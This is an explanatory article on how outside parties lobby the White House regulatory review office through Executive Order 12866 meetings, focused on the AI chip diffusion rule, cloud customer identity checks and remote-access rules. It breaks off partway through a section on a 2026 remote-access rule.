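# Executive Order 12866 meetings on AI rules: who lobbied the White House regulatory review office, and for what

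## How outside parties meet OIRA and what the public record shows

Since President Bill Clinton signed it on September 30, 1993, Executive Order 12866 has governed how the White House reviews federal regulations before agencies publish them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), conducts the reviews. While OIRA is reviewing a draft rule, anyone outside the executive branch can ask to give its officials their views in what is called a 12866 meeting. OIRA posts a log of these meetings on reginfo.gov, a government website, with the participants' names, the dates and any documents they submitted. Companies, trade groups and campaigners interested in rules on AI chips or cloud computing can request meetings too, and readers can check the log to see whether they took part in any.

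Most regulations never reach OIRA. Agencies issued 2,441 of them in 2025, by the count in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), while Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, puts the number of rules OIRA reviewed that year at 449, of which 98 were economically significant. (The two counts are not strictly comparable, since OIRA often reviews the same rule once as a proposal and again as a final text.)

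OIRA takes up only "significant regulatory actions". Section 3(f) of the White House's *Executive Order #12866* sets four tests, and a rule need meet only one:

- It may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm a sector, competition, jobs, health or safety.
- It may interfere with another agency's action.
- It may materially alter the budgetary impact of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programs.
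- It may raise "novel legal or policy issues".

A rule on a new technology can qualify on novelty alone, whatever it costs.

Section 3(d)(2) of the order determines whether chip export controls are subject to OIRA review. It excludes rules that pertain to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", except for "regulations involving the import or export of non-defense articles and services". Without that exception, the exclusion would cover most export controls. The order doesn't define a non-defense article, but on the ordinary reading a commercial AI chip is one, even when the reason for controlling it is military. Significant chip rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, therefore go to OIRA. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, restated the exclusion and the exception in guidance to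 agencies in April 2025 (Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*). The administrator can also exempt a category of rules under section 3(d)(4) or waive review of a single rule. In either case there is no review, so nobody can request a meeting.

### One meeting from start to finish

On August 20, 2026, OIRA received a proposed rule from the Department of Homeland Security on fees for Optional Practical Training. The rule's page in OIRA's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* listings showed its Regulatory Identification Number (RIN), 1653-AB01, and links to view meetings on the rule and to request a new one. The first four digits of a RIN identify the agency, and the last four characters identify the rulemaking. Agencies publish RINs in the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of planned rules, and in their Federal Register notices. Requesters can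 enter the RIN in the request form or, if they don't have it, find the rule in the list of pending reviews and follow the link there.

According to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Request for Comments* (January 2024), the form collected the name of the rule, the names and affiliations of everyone attending for the outside party, and electronic copies of any briefing papers. The requester also had to acknowledge that all of this would become public. Under OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings*, a scheduler then emails the requester, who may lose the slot if they don't confirm within two working days. Requesters can add people and papers before the day of the meeting and for 24 hours after it ends, but not on the day itself.

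The meeting is a 30-minute call by telephone, WebEx or Zoom, though before the pandemic OIRA mostly received visitors in person in Washington. OIRA staff introduce the officials on the call, who may include people from the agency that wrote the rule, and then invite the requester to speak. The officials are then in what OIRA calls "listening mode". They may ask clarifying questions, but they cannot answer questions about the substance of the rule, and they do not provide a copy of the draft.

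Visitors therefore have to discuss a draft that only the government has read. This limits them only slightly when OIRA is reviewing the final version of a rule, because they can work from the agency's published proposal. When no proposal has been published, they have to rely on press reports, leaks or guesswork. OIRA reminds requesters that the meeting is not a vote and advises them to pick the few issues they know best, bring data or first-hand experience, and suggest alternatives, including substitute wording.

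### What section 6(b)(4) requires

Section 6(b)(4) of the order requires OIRA to keep a log. It also allows only the OIRA administrator "or a particular designee" to receive oral communications from outsiders about the substance of a rule under review. In practice the designees are OIRA staff. An outsider is any person "not employed by the executive branch of the Federal Government", which includes members of Congress and their aides, foreign diplomats, and company lobbyists.

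OIRA must invite a representative of the issuing agency to any meeting with outside parties. Within 10 working days, it must also send the agency every written communication from outsiders, along with the dates of all substantive conversations and the names of those involved, including phone calls and meetings the agency did not attend. BIS would therefore know who had spoken to OIRA about a chip rule and what documents they had submitted, even if nobody from BIS took part.

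OIRA must keep a public log of the status of each rule under review, the written communications it has forwarded, and the dates, names and subject matter of all substantive conversations with outsiders. After the rule is published, OIRA must also release the documents it exchanged with the agency during the review. Section 6(a)(3)(E) requires the agency to identify the substantive changes between the draft it submitted and the published rule, and to mark those it made at OIRA's suggestion. These documents are the starting point for checking whether a meeting changed a rule.

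Section 10 of Executive Order 12866 gives outsiders no right they can enforce against the government in court, so a person who suspects that OIRA left a meeting out of the log cannot sue under the order.

### Comments, and rules that skip them

A 12866 meeting is separate from the public comment process. Normally an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments, and then issues a final rule. The order recommends a comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. Views given only to OIRA do not count as comments, because OIRA is not the agency making the rule. OIRA warns in its guide that the agency "need not" consider them when it responds to the public. Anyone who wants an issue in the agency's administrative record has to raise it with the agency during the comment period.

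For an ordinary rule, an outsider has up to three formal chances to give its views: a meeting while OIRA reviews the proposal, the comment period, and another meeting while OIRA reviews the final text. An interim final rule removes most of these chances because the agency issues it with legal force first and invites comments afterwards. Agencies often do this by invoking the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs federal rulemaking. The exception applies where advance comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. BIS issued an interim final rule on AI diffusion in January 2025, setting worldwide licensing for advanced chips.

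When an agency issues a rule before asking for comments, a call with OIRA is the only formal chance to object on the public record before the rule becomes law. Visitors are also least likely to know what the draft contains for this kind of rule. The advice to put everything in a written comment is of little immediate help, since the agency has not yet asked for comments. A company that objects has to make its case to OIRA without seeing the draft, then make it again to the agency after the rule has been issued.

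### The 2023 guidance and what became of it

In April 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14094, which directed OIRA to reduce "the risk or the appearance of disparate and undue influence" on rules. That December OIRA issued *Guidance Implementing Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14094 (Modernizing Regulatory Review)* (2023), the fullest public statement of how the office handles meeting requests.

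OIRA described its policy as an "open door". It would make all reasonable efforts to meet anyone who asked, would not rank requests by the requester's size, politics or opinions, and would not seek out people to meet. It would generally not meet the same requester twice during a single review of a rule at a given stage. But OIRA does not treat a request from a coalition as a duplicate of requests from its members, so a trade association and each of its member companies could all hold separate calls on one rule.

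The guidance also covered hired representatives, such as law firms that request meetings on behalf of clients. Until then, OIRA had required only the name of the person making the request, and naming the firm and the client was optional. OIRA now committed to making both mandatory. Changing the form required another round of public notice under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which OIRA began in January 2024. Later that year, OIRA's supporting statement, *Information on Meetings with Outside Parties Pursuant to Executive Order 12866* (2024), still described the client fields as a proposal. Neither document shows when, or whether, the fields went live, so a law firm listed alone in a log entry may still have had a client.

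OIRA found in its own data that most regulatory actions drew fewer than five meeting requests, and that a single review rarely drew more than 50. In 2024, it estimated about 700 requests a year across the whole government. For the rare rule that drew more requests than staff could handle, OIRA said it would first schedule requesters who had not taken part in a meeting for three years, then groups that had chosen to combine their requests.

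President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14094 on his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), and told two of his policy directors to review everything the government had done under Biden's order. In *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, the Economic Policy Institute counted OIRA's new systems for public participation among the positive changes that Biden's order had started.

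This never put the meetings at risk, because they rest on the 1993 order, which Trump kept. Executive Order 14215, printed in the Federal Register (2025), extended that order to the independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, so their significant rules now go to OIRA too. In April 2025, Clark listed "hosting calls requested by the public" among OIRA's core responsibilities. The August 2026 entry still had the request link, one of the shortcuts OIRA introduced in 2023.

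It is unclear whether OIRA still follows the rest of the 2023 guidance. In mid-2026 its how-to page still cited Biden's order as if it were in force and gave that order's $200 million threshold, although Trump's revocation in January 2025 had restored the 1993 order's $100 million threshold. Because the page is so out of date, it is weak evidence that staff still apply the limit on repeat meetings or the priority for newcomers. But none of the memoranda that OMB lists for 2025 and the first half of 2026 has a title suggesting a replacement. The 2023 practices most likely continue by habit, and OIRA could probably drop them without announcing it.

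### Shorter reviews since October 2025

Meetings can happen only while a review is open. The order allows 90 days for a review. The OMB director can approve one extension of up to 30 days, and the review can run longer if the agency head asks. Crews puts the typical review at about two and a half months.

On October 21, 2025, Clark issued memorandum M-25-36, which sharply cut OIRA's review time for deregulatory actions, as the law firm Arnold & Porter details in *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push To Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025). OIRA will presume a limit of 28 days for a deregulatory action with a factual record behind it, and 14 days for the repeal or revision of a rule that is "facially unlawful". OIRA can take longer on complex or high-impact rules, and a missed deadline does not count as approval. Clark also urged agencies to use the good cause exception to repeal unlawful rules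 without first seeking public comment. He blamed the "ossification of the regulatory process" for slowing agencies down, as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). Susan Dudley, a former OIRA administrator who directs the GW Regulatory Studies Center, feared a loss of "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability".

Arnold & Porter also reported that OIRA cancelled a number of meetings without warning when it finished a review in considerably less than 90 days. The review covered an Environmental Protection Agency proposal about PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The firm did not show that the memorandum was the cause, and OIRA had cautioned in 2023 that it might cancel meetings if a review ended early. But a 14-day limit makes such cancellations much more likely.

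Clark has since left OIRA, according to E&E News' *Jeff Clark exits White House regs office*, but the memorandum was still on OMB's list in mid-2026. For AI rules, it would leave less time to oppose deregulation than to oppose new restrictions. Arnold & Porter note that the memorandum does not define a deregulatory action, but guidance from Trump's first term described one as an action with a total cost below zero. A rule that lifted a licensing requirement on chips would probably qualify. People who wanted to keep the requirement would then have two to four weeks to notice the review, request a call and hold it, while opponents of a new restriction would normally have up to 90 days.

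### What the log leaves out

An entry in the log is good evidence that a named person sought or held a meeting about a named rule. OIRA marks each entry as completed, scheduled or "no show", and only a completed entry indicates that the meeting took place.

OIRA and agency staff do not take minutes of what people say at these meetings. The order requires OIRA to record the subject matter, but an entry can meet that requirement with little more than the title of the rule. If the visitors uploaded a slide deck or a letter, a reader can see what they wanted. Otherwise, the entry shows only that they were interested in the rule, not whether they wanted it stronger, weaker or dropped. In 2024, OIRA proposed letting requesters add a short public summary of their views.

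Section 6(b)(4) also limits the log to conversations with OIRA personnel. Other White House staff work on chip policy, including the staffs of the national security adviser and the president's economic and science advisers. The order covers those offices only under section 7, which applies when agencies or OMB cannot settle a dispute over a rule and send it to the president or vice president. During that period, outsiders who approach the advisers about the rule must do so in writing, and the advisers must pass the letters on for the public docket. At any other time, a chief executive can telephone the national security adviser about a chip rule, and the order does not require anyone to record the call. The log does not cover meetings at BIS or conversations with OIRA before BIS submits a draft.

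OIRA's meeting log has no entries for rules that never went to review, either because OIRA did not consider them significant or because the agency dropped them first. A company may have fought such a rule hard in public letters and comments to the agency without any record of it on reginfo.gov. Even when a rule did go to review, those letters and comments are evidence only of the company's position, not of a meeting with OIRA.

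## Chip export controls and the AI diffusion rule

Between October 2022 and January 2025, BIS issued its main controls on advanced chips as interim final rules, so outsiders' only formal chance to object beforehand was a call with OIRA. Chipmakers, cloud companies or supporters of the controls may have met OIRA, but no 12866 meeting is confirmed for any of these rules. OIRA's search page, *E.O. 12866 Meetings*, counts 8,241 meetings across the government, but none of the entries for the chip rules was available to check. Most of the dates of OIRA's reviews are also unconfirmed.

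| Rule | Made public | Published in the Federal Register | OIRA announced receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and supercomputer controls (RIN 0694-AI94) | October 7, 2022 | October 13, 2022 | Unconfirmed |
| Updated chip controls (RIN 0694-AI94) and controls on chipmaking items | October 18, 2023 | October 25, 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| Final rule following up the 2022 controls | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | November 27, 2023 |
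| Further chip and chipmaking controls | December 2, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| AI diffusion rule (RIN 0694-AJ90) | January 13, 2025 | January 15, 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Rescission of the AI diffusion rule | May 13, 2025 (announcement) | Unconfirmed | May 7, 2025 |

BIS gave the release dates for the first three sets of controls in three briefing notices: *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022), a 2023 notice with the same title, and *Public Briefing on Changes to Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The two OIRA dates come from the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News, in *BIS Sends Semiconductor Final Rule to OMB* (2023) and *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025). BIS reused the 2022 rule's RIN for its October 2023 update, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, so only the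 meeting dates in the log would show which version the visitors came to discuss.

The diffusion rule was more likely released on January 13 than on January 10, the date BIS (2025) gave in its briefing notice. Officials briefed reporters on Sunday, January 12, a day before the official release, according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025).

OIRA almost certainly reviewed the diffusion rule. The Federal Register record for BIS's rule (2025) marks it as significant, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip industry's trade group, wrote in its comments that BIS had sent the rule to OMB in the administration's final days. So outsiders probably had time to request a call, though perhaps not much.

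### How the diffusion rule worked

The earlier controls were mainly about China. Since 2018, the government has tried to keep China from obtaining or making advanced chips and from using them for AI (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*). In the diffusion rule, BIS required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). It made exceptions that depended on who was buying and where.

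BIS sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, France and Taiwan, faced no restrictions on chip sales. Twenty-two countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, stayed under the existing controls. Every other country fell into the middle tier, and most of the dispute was about how BIS treated that tier.

BIS set import limits in total processing performance (TPP), a score for how much computing a chip can do. A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP each year without a license, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. For larger purchases by buyers without trusted status, each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, put this at about 50,000 advanced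 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would deny further licenses by default. A government could double its country's quota by aligning its export controls and technology security with US policy.

Cloud companies could build bigger data centers abroad if they earned a trusted status. A company based in the United States or a top-tier country could become a "Universal Validated End User" by meeting US security standards. It could then place up to 7% of its AI computing capacity in any one middle-tier country, according to Defense One. A company based in the middle tier could qualify for a lesser national status and buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years. BIS also tied these permissions to where companies built their data centers. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes a license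 exception that required some computing capacity to be built in the countries whose companies could use it.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that are needed to run it. BIS restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with exceptions for companies headquartered in the United States or allied countries. It exempted models with published weights.

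BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, the day the comment period closed. They had until January 2026 to meet some of the data center requirements.

### Complaints about how BIS made the rule

Five trade associations wrote to the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser on December 20, 2024, more than three weeks before BIS published the rule. The letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), was from TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association. The associations said that BIS was preparing an interim final rule without meaningful consultation and asked for a standard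 rulemaking.

On January 13, 2025, hours after the diffusion rule came out, six associations sent President Biden a second letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council signed again, joined by the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and two other semiconductor groups. Their complaints were almost entirely about procedure: BIS had not published even an advance notice, and any mistakes would be left to an administration that had played no part in writing the rule. They asked Biden to have officials "immediately cease publication of last-minute regulations". Three days later, BIS published another chip rule, on the checks that chip factories must make.

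Both groups copied their letters to Shalanda Young, then the director of OMB, OIRA's parent office. Copying her is not evidence that either group had a 12866 meeting.

The complaint about consultation needs some qualification, because the largest companies had evidently made their views known. Fortune (2025), citing the Times, reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against the rule without success. In April the Semiconductor Industry Association said only that there had been no "formal" industry consultation, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. BIS described extensive consideration within the government, but it could have done that and still asked the industry very little.

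BIS could also legally skip the proposal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement for advance comment. The December letter's signatories had learned that the rule was designated "not economically significant". They argued that an industry worth far more than $200 million plainly met the threshold for a significant rule, which in their view would have required public participation. The designation looks hard to defend, but the $200 million test, then in force under Biden's order, mostly determined how much cost-benefit analysis an agency had to give OIRA. Meeting the threshold would not have given the associations a comment period.

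### Complaints about lost markets and compliance

The opponents mainly feared that foreign customers would buy from China. In December the associations warned that governments in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East would see the caps as an attempt to hold back their development and would turn to Chinese suppliers. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the caps, because exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, and BIS did not have the staff to police a global licensing system.

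Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote on January 5 in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 percent and hand it to China. He linked to a newspaper article there but showed no calculation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's comments of April 15, 2025 are more useful, because they set out how particular provisions would misfire:

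- Every middle-tier country had the same quota, so Luxembourg could import as much computing power as India.
- A single large cloud company could use up a country's whole quota. Companies would therefore apply early and ask for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors.
- Partly finished chips could count against several countries' quotas as they crossed borders during manufacturing. In the association's hypothetical example, chips with 0.9 million TPP of real capacity counted as 2.7 million.
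- Some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP in two years. At that rate, a fixed license-free limit would soon cover only a quarter as many chips.

The association also objected that BIS had created new country tiers when it already had country groups for export controls. It complained that the middle tier included more than twenty NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia. That count is slightly too high, though the objection still holds. NATO has 32 members, and excluding the United States and the 12 allies in the top tier leaves 19.

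The association's evidence on Chinese competition is thinner. It cited news reports that Alibaba was expanding its AI services overseas and that Huawei had opened a data center in Egypt. These reports show that Chinese cloud companies were seeking customers abroad, but not that Chinese firms could supply comparable chips in the quantities that middle-tier countries would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The association itself asked that future controls be based on a verifiable assessment of Chinese firms' ability to do so.

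### Where the opponents disagreed

Nvidia came closest to wanting the whole rule withdrawn. In a statement published with the rule, its vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". He said the controls would reach technology already found in gaming PCs and would do nothing for US security. Finkle proposed no amendments, but he praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to a return to similar policies.

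Oracle accepted more regulation than Nvidia did. Glueck agreed that the government must control foreign access to GPUs for designing weapons of mass destruction and developing the most advanced AI models, and wanted BIS to write a rule for those uses and for a limited set of very large buyers. Glueck thought diverting chips on a dangerous scale would be easy to spot, since data centers with hundreds of thousands of GPUs "draw so much power you can see them from Mars", and suggested that the government find out who controlled those sites and who their customers were.

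The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a "significant rethink" but also proposed detailed changes. It wanted BIS to use the existing country groups, loosen the limits on sales through distributors, and let companies repair and replace chips without new licenses. The association may have been preparing for either repeal or revision, since an organization counting only on repeal would have had little reason to go into such detail.

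Chipmakers and cloud companies had different reasons to dislike the trusted status. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that it would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud providers, at the expense of smaller US ones. Chipmakers have an interest in avoiding that because it would leave them with fewer customers. Oracle, which might have qualified for the status, considered it a burden. Companies would have to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and Glueck said that thousands of existing commercial data centers did not meet it and had no reason to. Some officials had argued that the rule would protect large US cloud companies from foreign competition, but Glueck replied that the companies did not need the help.

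The Semiconductor Industry Association ended its comments by noting that customers can use AI computing power without physically possessing a chip, through means that chip companies don't control. The association named no one, but its remark directs regulators' attention to cloud services.

The Information Technology Industry Council signed both letters, so its recorded position covers both the caps and the procedure. Neither letter shows whether the council would have accepted a revised version.

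### The case for the controls

Biden officials believed the United States had a lead in AI worth protecting and could easily lose it. One senior official told reporters that US models were six to 18 months ahead of China's, so "every minute counts". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said adversaries could use AI to run nuclear simulations, develop biological weapons and advance their militaries. BIS cited assessments by the intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said countries of concern were already using AI, including US-made AI, in harmful ways.

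These risks also explain why BIS regulated sales to countries that posed little threat themselves. China could still get restricted chips through smugglers and middlemen despite a ban on direct sales. The caps limited how much computing power could accumulate in any country whose controls the US government trusted less. The security requirements for data centers and the limits on model weights addressed theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of its training without needing the chips that trained it.

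Officials also rejected the claim that the rule would stifle trade. Many buyers had waited a long time for licenses, even for as few as 64 chips, and small orders would no longer need one. Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025) summarized the administration's position as saying that the rule would ease most exports for most buyers while adding safeguards for the most powerful technology. This addresses small buyers' complaint about paperwork, but it does much less for a cloud company planning a large data center in a middle-tier country, since that company would have faced caps and new security requirements.

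The two sides disagreed about whether Chinese firms could soon sell middle-tier customers enough good chips. If they could, the caps would reduce US companies' sales without denying anyone much computing power. If they could not, most customers would have to accept US terms, and the caps would slow the leakage of chips. The opponents had published little evidence on how many chips China could export, and the officials' public statements did not settle the question either.

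Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, also publicly backed the diffusion rule in April 2025 and asked BIS to lower the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could import without a license. No log entry shows whether OIRA met with Anthropic or any other supporter about the rule.

### How Oracle knew what was in the draft

OIRA does not share drafts, yet Glueck described this one in detail eight days before its release. Breaking Defense concluded that Glueck had evidently read a near-final version. The post supports this. Glueck named the new license exceptions by their acronyms and gave the dates of two government threat reports cited in the draft. Both reports appear in the published rule with the same dates. A general briefing could have covered the caps and tiers, but it probably would not have included the citations.

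Glueck did not explain how Oracle got this information. In December the associations referred more vaguely to "reports" of a forthcoming rule and described its scope "as we understand it". In January they said only that they had learned of the plans the month before. These statements do not identify a source, and many people could have passed on the details. The associations' January letter attributed the plans to the National Security Council as well as BIS, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub noted news reports that Biden officials had consulted President-elect Trump's team.

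Glueck's account also gives a rough idea of what changed at the end. As of January 5, the rule was due to take effect 60 days after publication, but the published version gave companies 120 days before they had to comply. Glueck counted 20 favored countries, and the final list had 18. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official under Biden, told Breaking Defense he understood that the administration had lengthened the comment period because of industry concerns. Companies may therefore have won extra time, but Horowitz did not say how they had made their case, and BIS said it delayed compliance to let companies study the rule and comment on it first.

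### The announced rescission

The delay left the decision to the next administration. Raimondo called 120 days "a very long comment period" and said she fully expected the incoming administration might make changes in response, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Horowitz thought Trump's approach was hard to predict because some of his allies wanted tougher restrictions on China and others wanted to sell more technology abroad.

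The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments a month early to give the new administration time to act before May 15. On May 7, OIRA announced that it had received a rescission from BIS, which created another opportunity for 12866 meetings, this time for supporters of the rule as well. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and had begun formally rescinding it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The announcement came two days before companies had to comply and the comment period ended. The count on the public docket eventually reached 67 comments.

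The rule remained in the regulations after the announcement. A month later, BIS had not issued an official replacement, and one consultant was not yet comfortable advising clients to ignore the restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025). BIS sent OIRA a draft replacement in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

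## Rules on cloud customers, remote access and AI developers

A company that cannot buy restricted AI chips may still rent computing time on them, as the Semiconductor Industry Association noted in its comments on the diffusion rule. BIS has written two rules that affect such rentals. In January 2024 it proposed the IaaS rule, which would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, mainly to deter cyberattacks. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule that requires a license for chips in data centers that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power.

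No 12866 meeting is confirmed for either rule, but cloud companies and trade associations may have met OIRA about both. As with the chip rules, the log entries were not available to check.

### What the IaaS rule would require

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means rented servers, storage and networks on which customers run software they choose. The rule began with Executive Order 13984, which Trump (2021) signed on January 19, the last full day of his first term. His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien (2021), said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose identity checks, but the department took three years.

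The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes a loophole that foreign attackers use. They rent US servers to steal data, spy or target critical infrastructure, then quickly move to other rented servers. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, and without those records US investigators can obtain little through legal process.

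Under the proposal, each provider would write a customer identification program. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who hold at least 25% of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. Providers could choose their own verification methods, as long as these gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would also have to say what they would do if verification failed, such as refusing to open the account.

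BIS defined the category of services broadly to include free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users, but not domain name registration. US resellers would have the same duties as the original provider. US providers would also have to make their foreign resellers run their own identification programs.

President Biden added AI to the rulemaking in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. A provider would have to report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities. Foreign resellers would send these reports through their US provider. BIS left the technical definition of these models for later, noting that it might include a threshold for the amount of computing used in training.

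The Commerce Department could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in a country where many people used US cloud services for attacks, but it would have to investigate first.

### Two reviews at OIRA

OIRA reviewed the rulemaking twice, according to posts collected with Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Cyber-Enabled Activities NPRM* (2024). OIRA announced on August 5, 2021 that it had received an advance notice, in which an agency asks questions before proposing a rule, and cleared it 39 days later. It received the proposed rule on August 16, 2023 and cleared it on January 19, 2024. (The blog's later post gives the year of receipt as 2024, but its August 17, 2023 post shows that it was 2023.) These dates have not been checked against reginfo.gov.

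The second review therefore lasted about 156 days, well past the usual 90-day limit even with the OMB director's extension.

Biden's AI order probably accounts for some of the delay. He signed it on October 30, 2023, 75 days into the review, and the proposal BIS published in January carried out the order's instructions on AI training reports and foreign resellers. The draft BIS submitted in August predated the order, so BIS must have revised it substantially while OIRA had it. A cloud company that met OIRA in September could easily have missed the chance to discuss the training reports, and under OIRA's later guidance it would generally not have received a second meeting in the same review.

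Visitors had more information than they had for the chip rules. They could read Trump's order and the questions in the 2021 notice, and could expect a comment period after the review.

### What commenters won before the proposal

The 2021 notice drew 21 comments, which BIS summarized without saying who wrote them. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but most warned of substantial compliance costs. Some expected skilled attackers to get around the checks. Others feared that restrictions on particular countries or customers would send business to cloud companies headquartered abroad.

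BIS accepted several of their requests. It excluded the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, as every commenter who addressed the question had asked. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers after public feedback that verifying them would be too burdensome. It also let providers adjust their programs to their own risks and apply for an exemption if they followed good security practices. Some commenters had opposed any exemptions because they said these would defeat the order's purpose.

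These changes can be traced to written comments, because BIS described the requests and its response to them in the proposal. Meetings with OIRA aren't needed to explain them.

### The objections in 2024

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, supported the goal of the 2024 proposal but opposed almost everything about the method. ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that providers could not limit identity checks to foreigners, because anyone could avoid a check by claiming to be American unless Americans had to prove it. BIS evidently had doubts too, since it asked commenters whether the data it wanted would be enough to tell foreign customers from others.

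ITIF's objection about cost was mostly about labor. Few countries have widely used electronic identification, so staff would have to examine documents remotely, in many languages, while customers waited for their accounts. ITIF also expected hackers to target the companies that stored scans of customers' identity papers. It questioned whether the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 allowed providers to give customer records to the government in this way, and predicted a conflict with European privacy regulators.

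ITIF was most concerned that the checks would burden law-abiding customers and miss attackers. Attackers could use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. ITIF gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers that had kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years, partly by using valid accounts. Law-abiding foreigners who disliked the paperwork could choose a provider outside the United States.

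That example is weaker than it looks because it mainly concerns how hackers stay inside a victim's network, whereas BIS wanted to make it harder to rent one server after another anonymously. Identity checks could slow less capable attackers and leave investigators a trail, even if a state-backed group got past them. ITIF was right that the government had published little evidence of how often the checks would do either. The same lack of evidence makes it hard to say how many legitimate customers would leave.

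ITIF objected separately to the AI reports. It argued that foreign companies would not want the US government to know what they were training, and that cloud providers did not normally collect that information. It also argued that a developer with bad intentions could keep its training run just below whatever threshold BIS chose.

ITIF also wanted BIS to reverse the structure of the exemptions, so that providers with good security would get a clear, lasting exemption and only those that did too little would face the extra duties. It complained that, under the proposal, the Commerce Department could grant an exemption and then arbitrarily take it away.

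ITIF is not a cloud provider, and the positions of individual cloud companies on the 2024 proposal are unconfirmed.

### After the comment period

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. It is unconfirmed whether BIS ever sent OIRA a final version, or what the proposal's current status is. The AI reports lost their original basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but the basic identity checks are based on an order Trump issued in 2021.

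A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants for certain chip export licenses to show that the recipient will screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Applicants must also list remote users that are located in, or have ultimate owners in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. These requirements apply only to companies seeking those licenses, whereas the IaaS rule would apply to US providers in general.

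### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore give a Chinese company remote access to chips that nobody could ship to China without a license.

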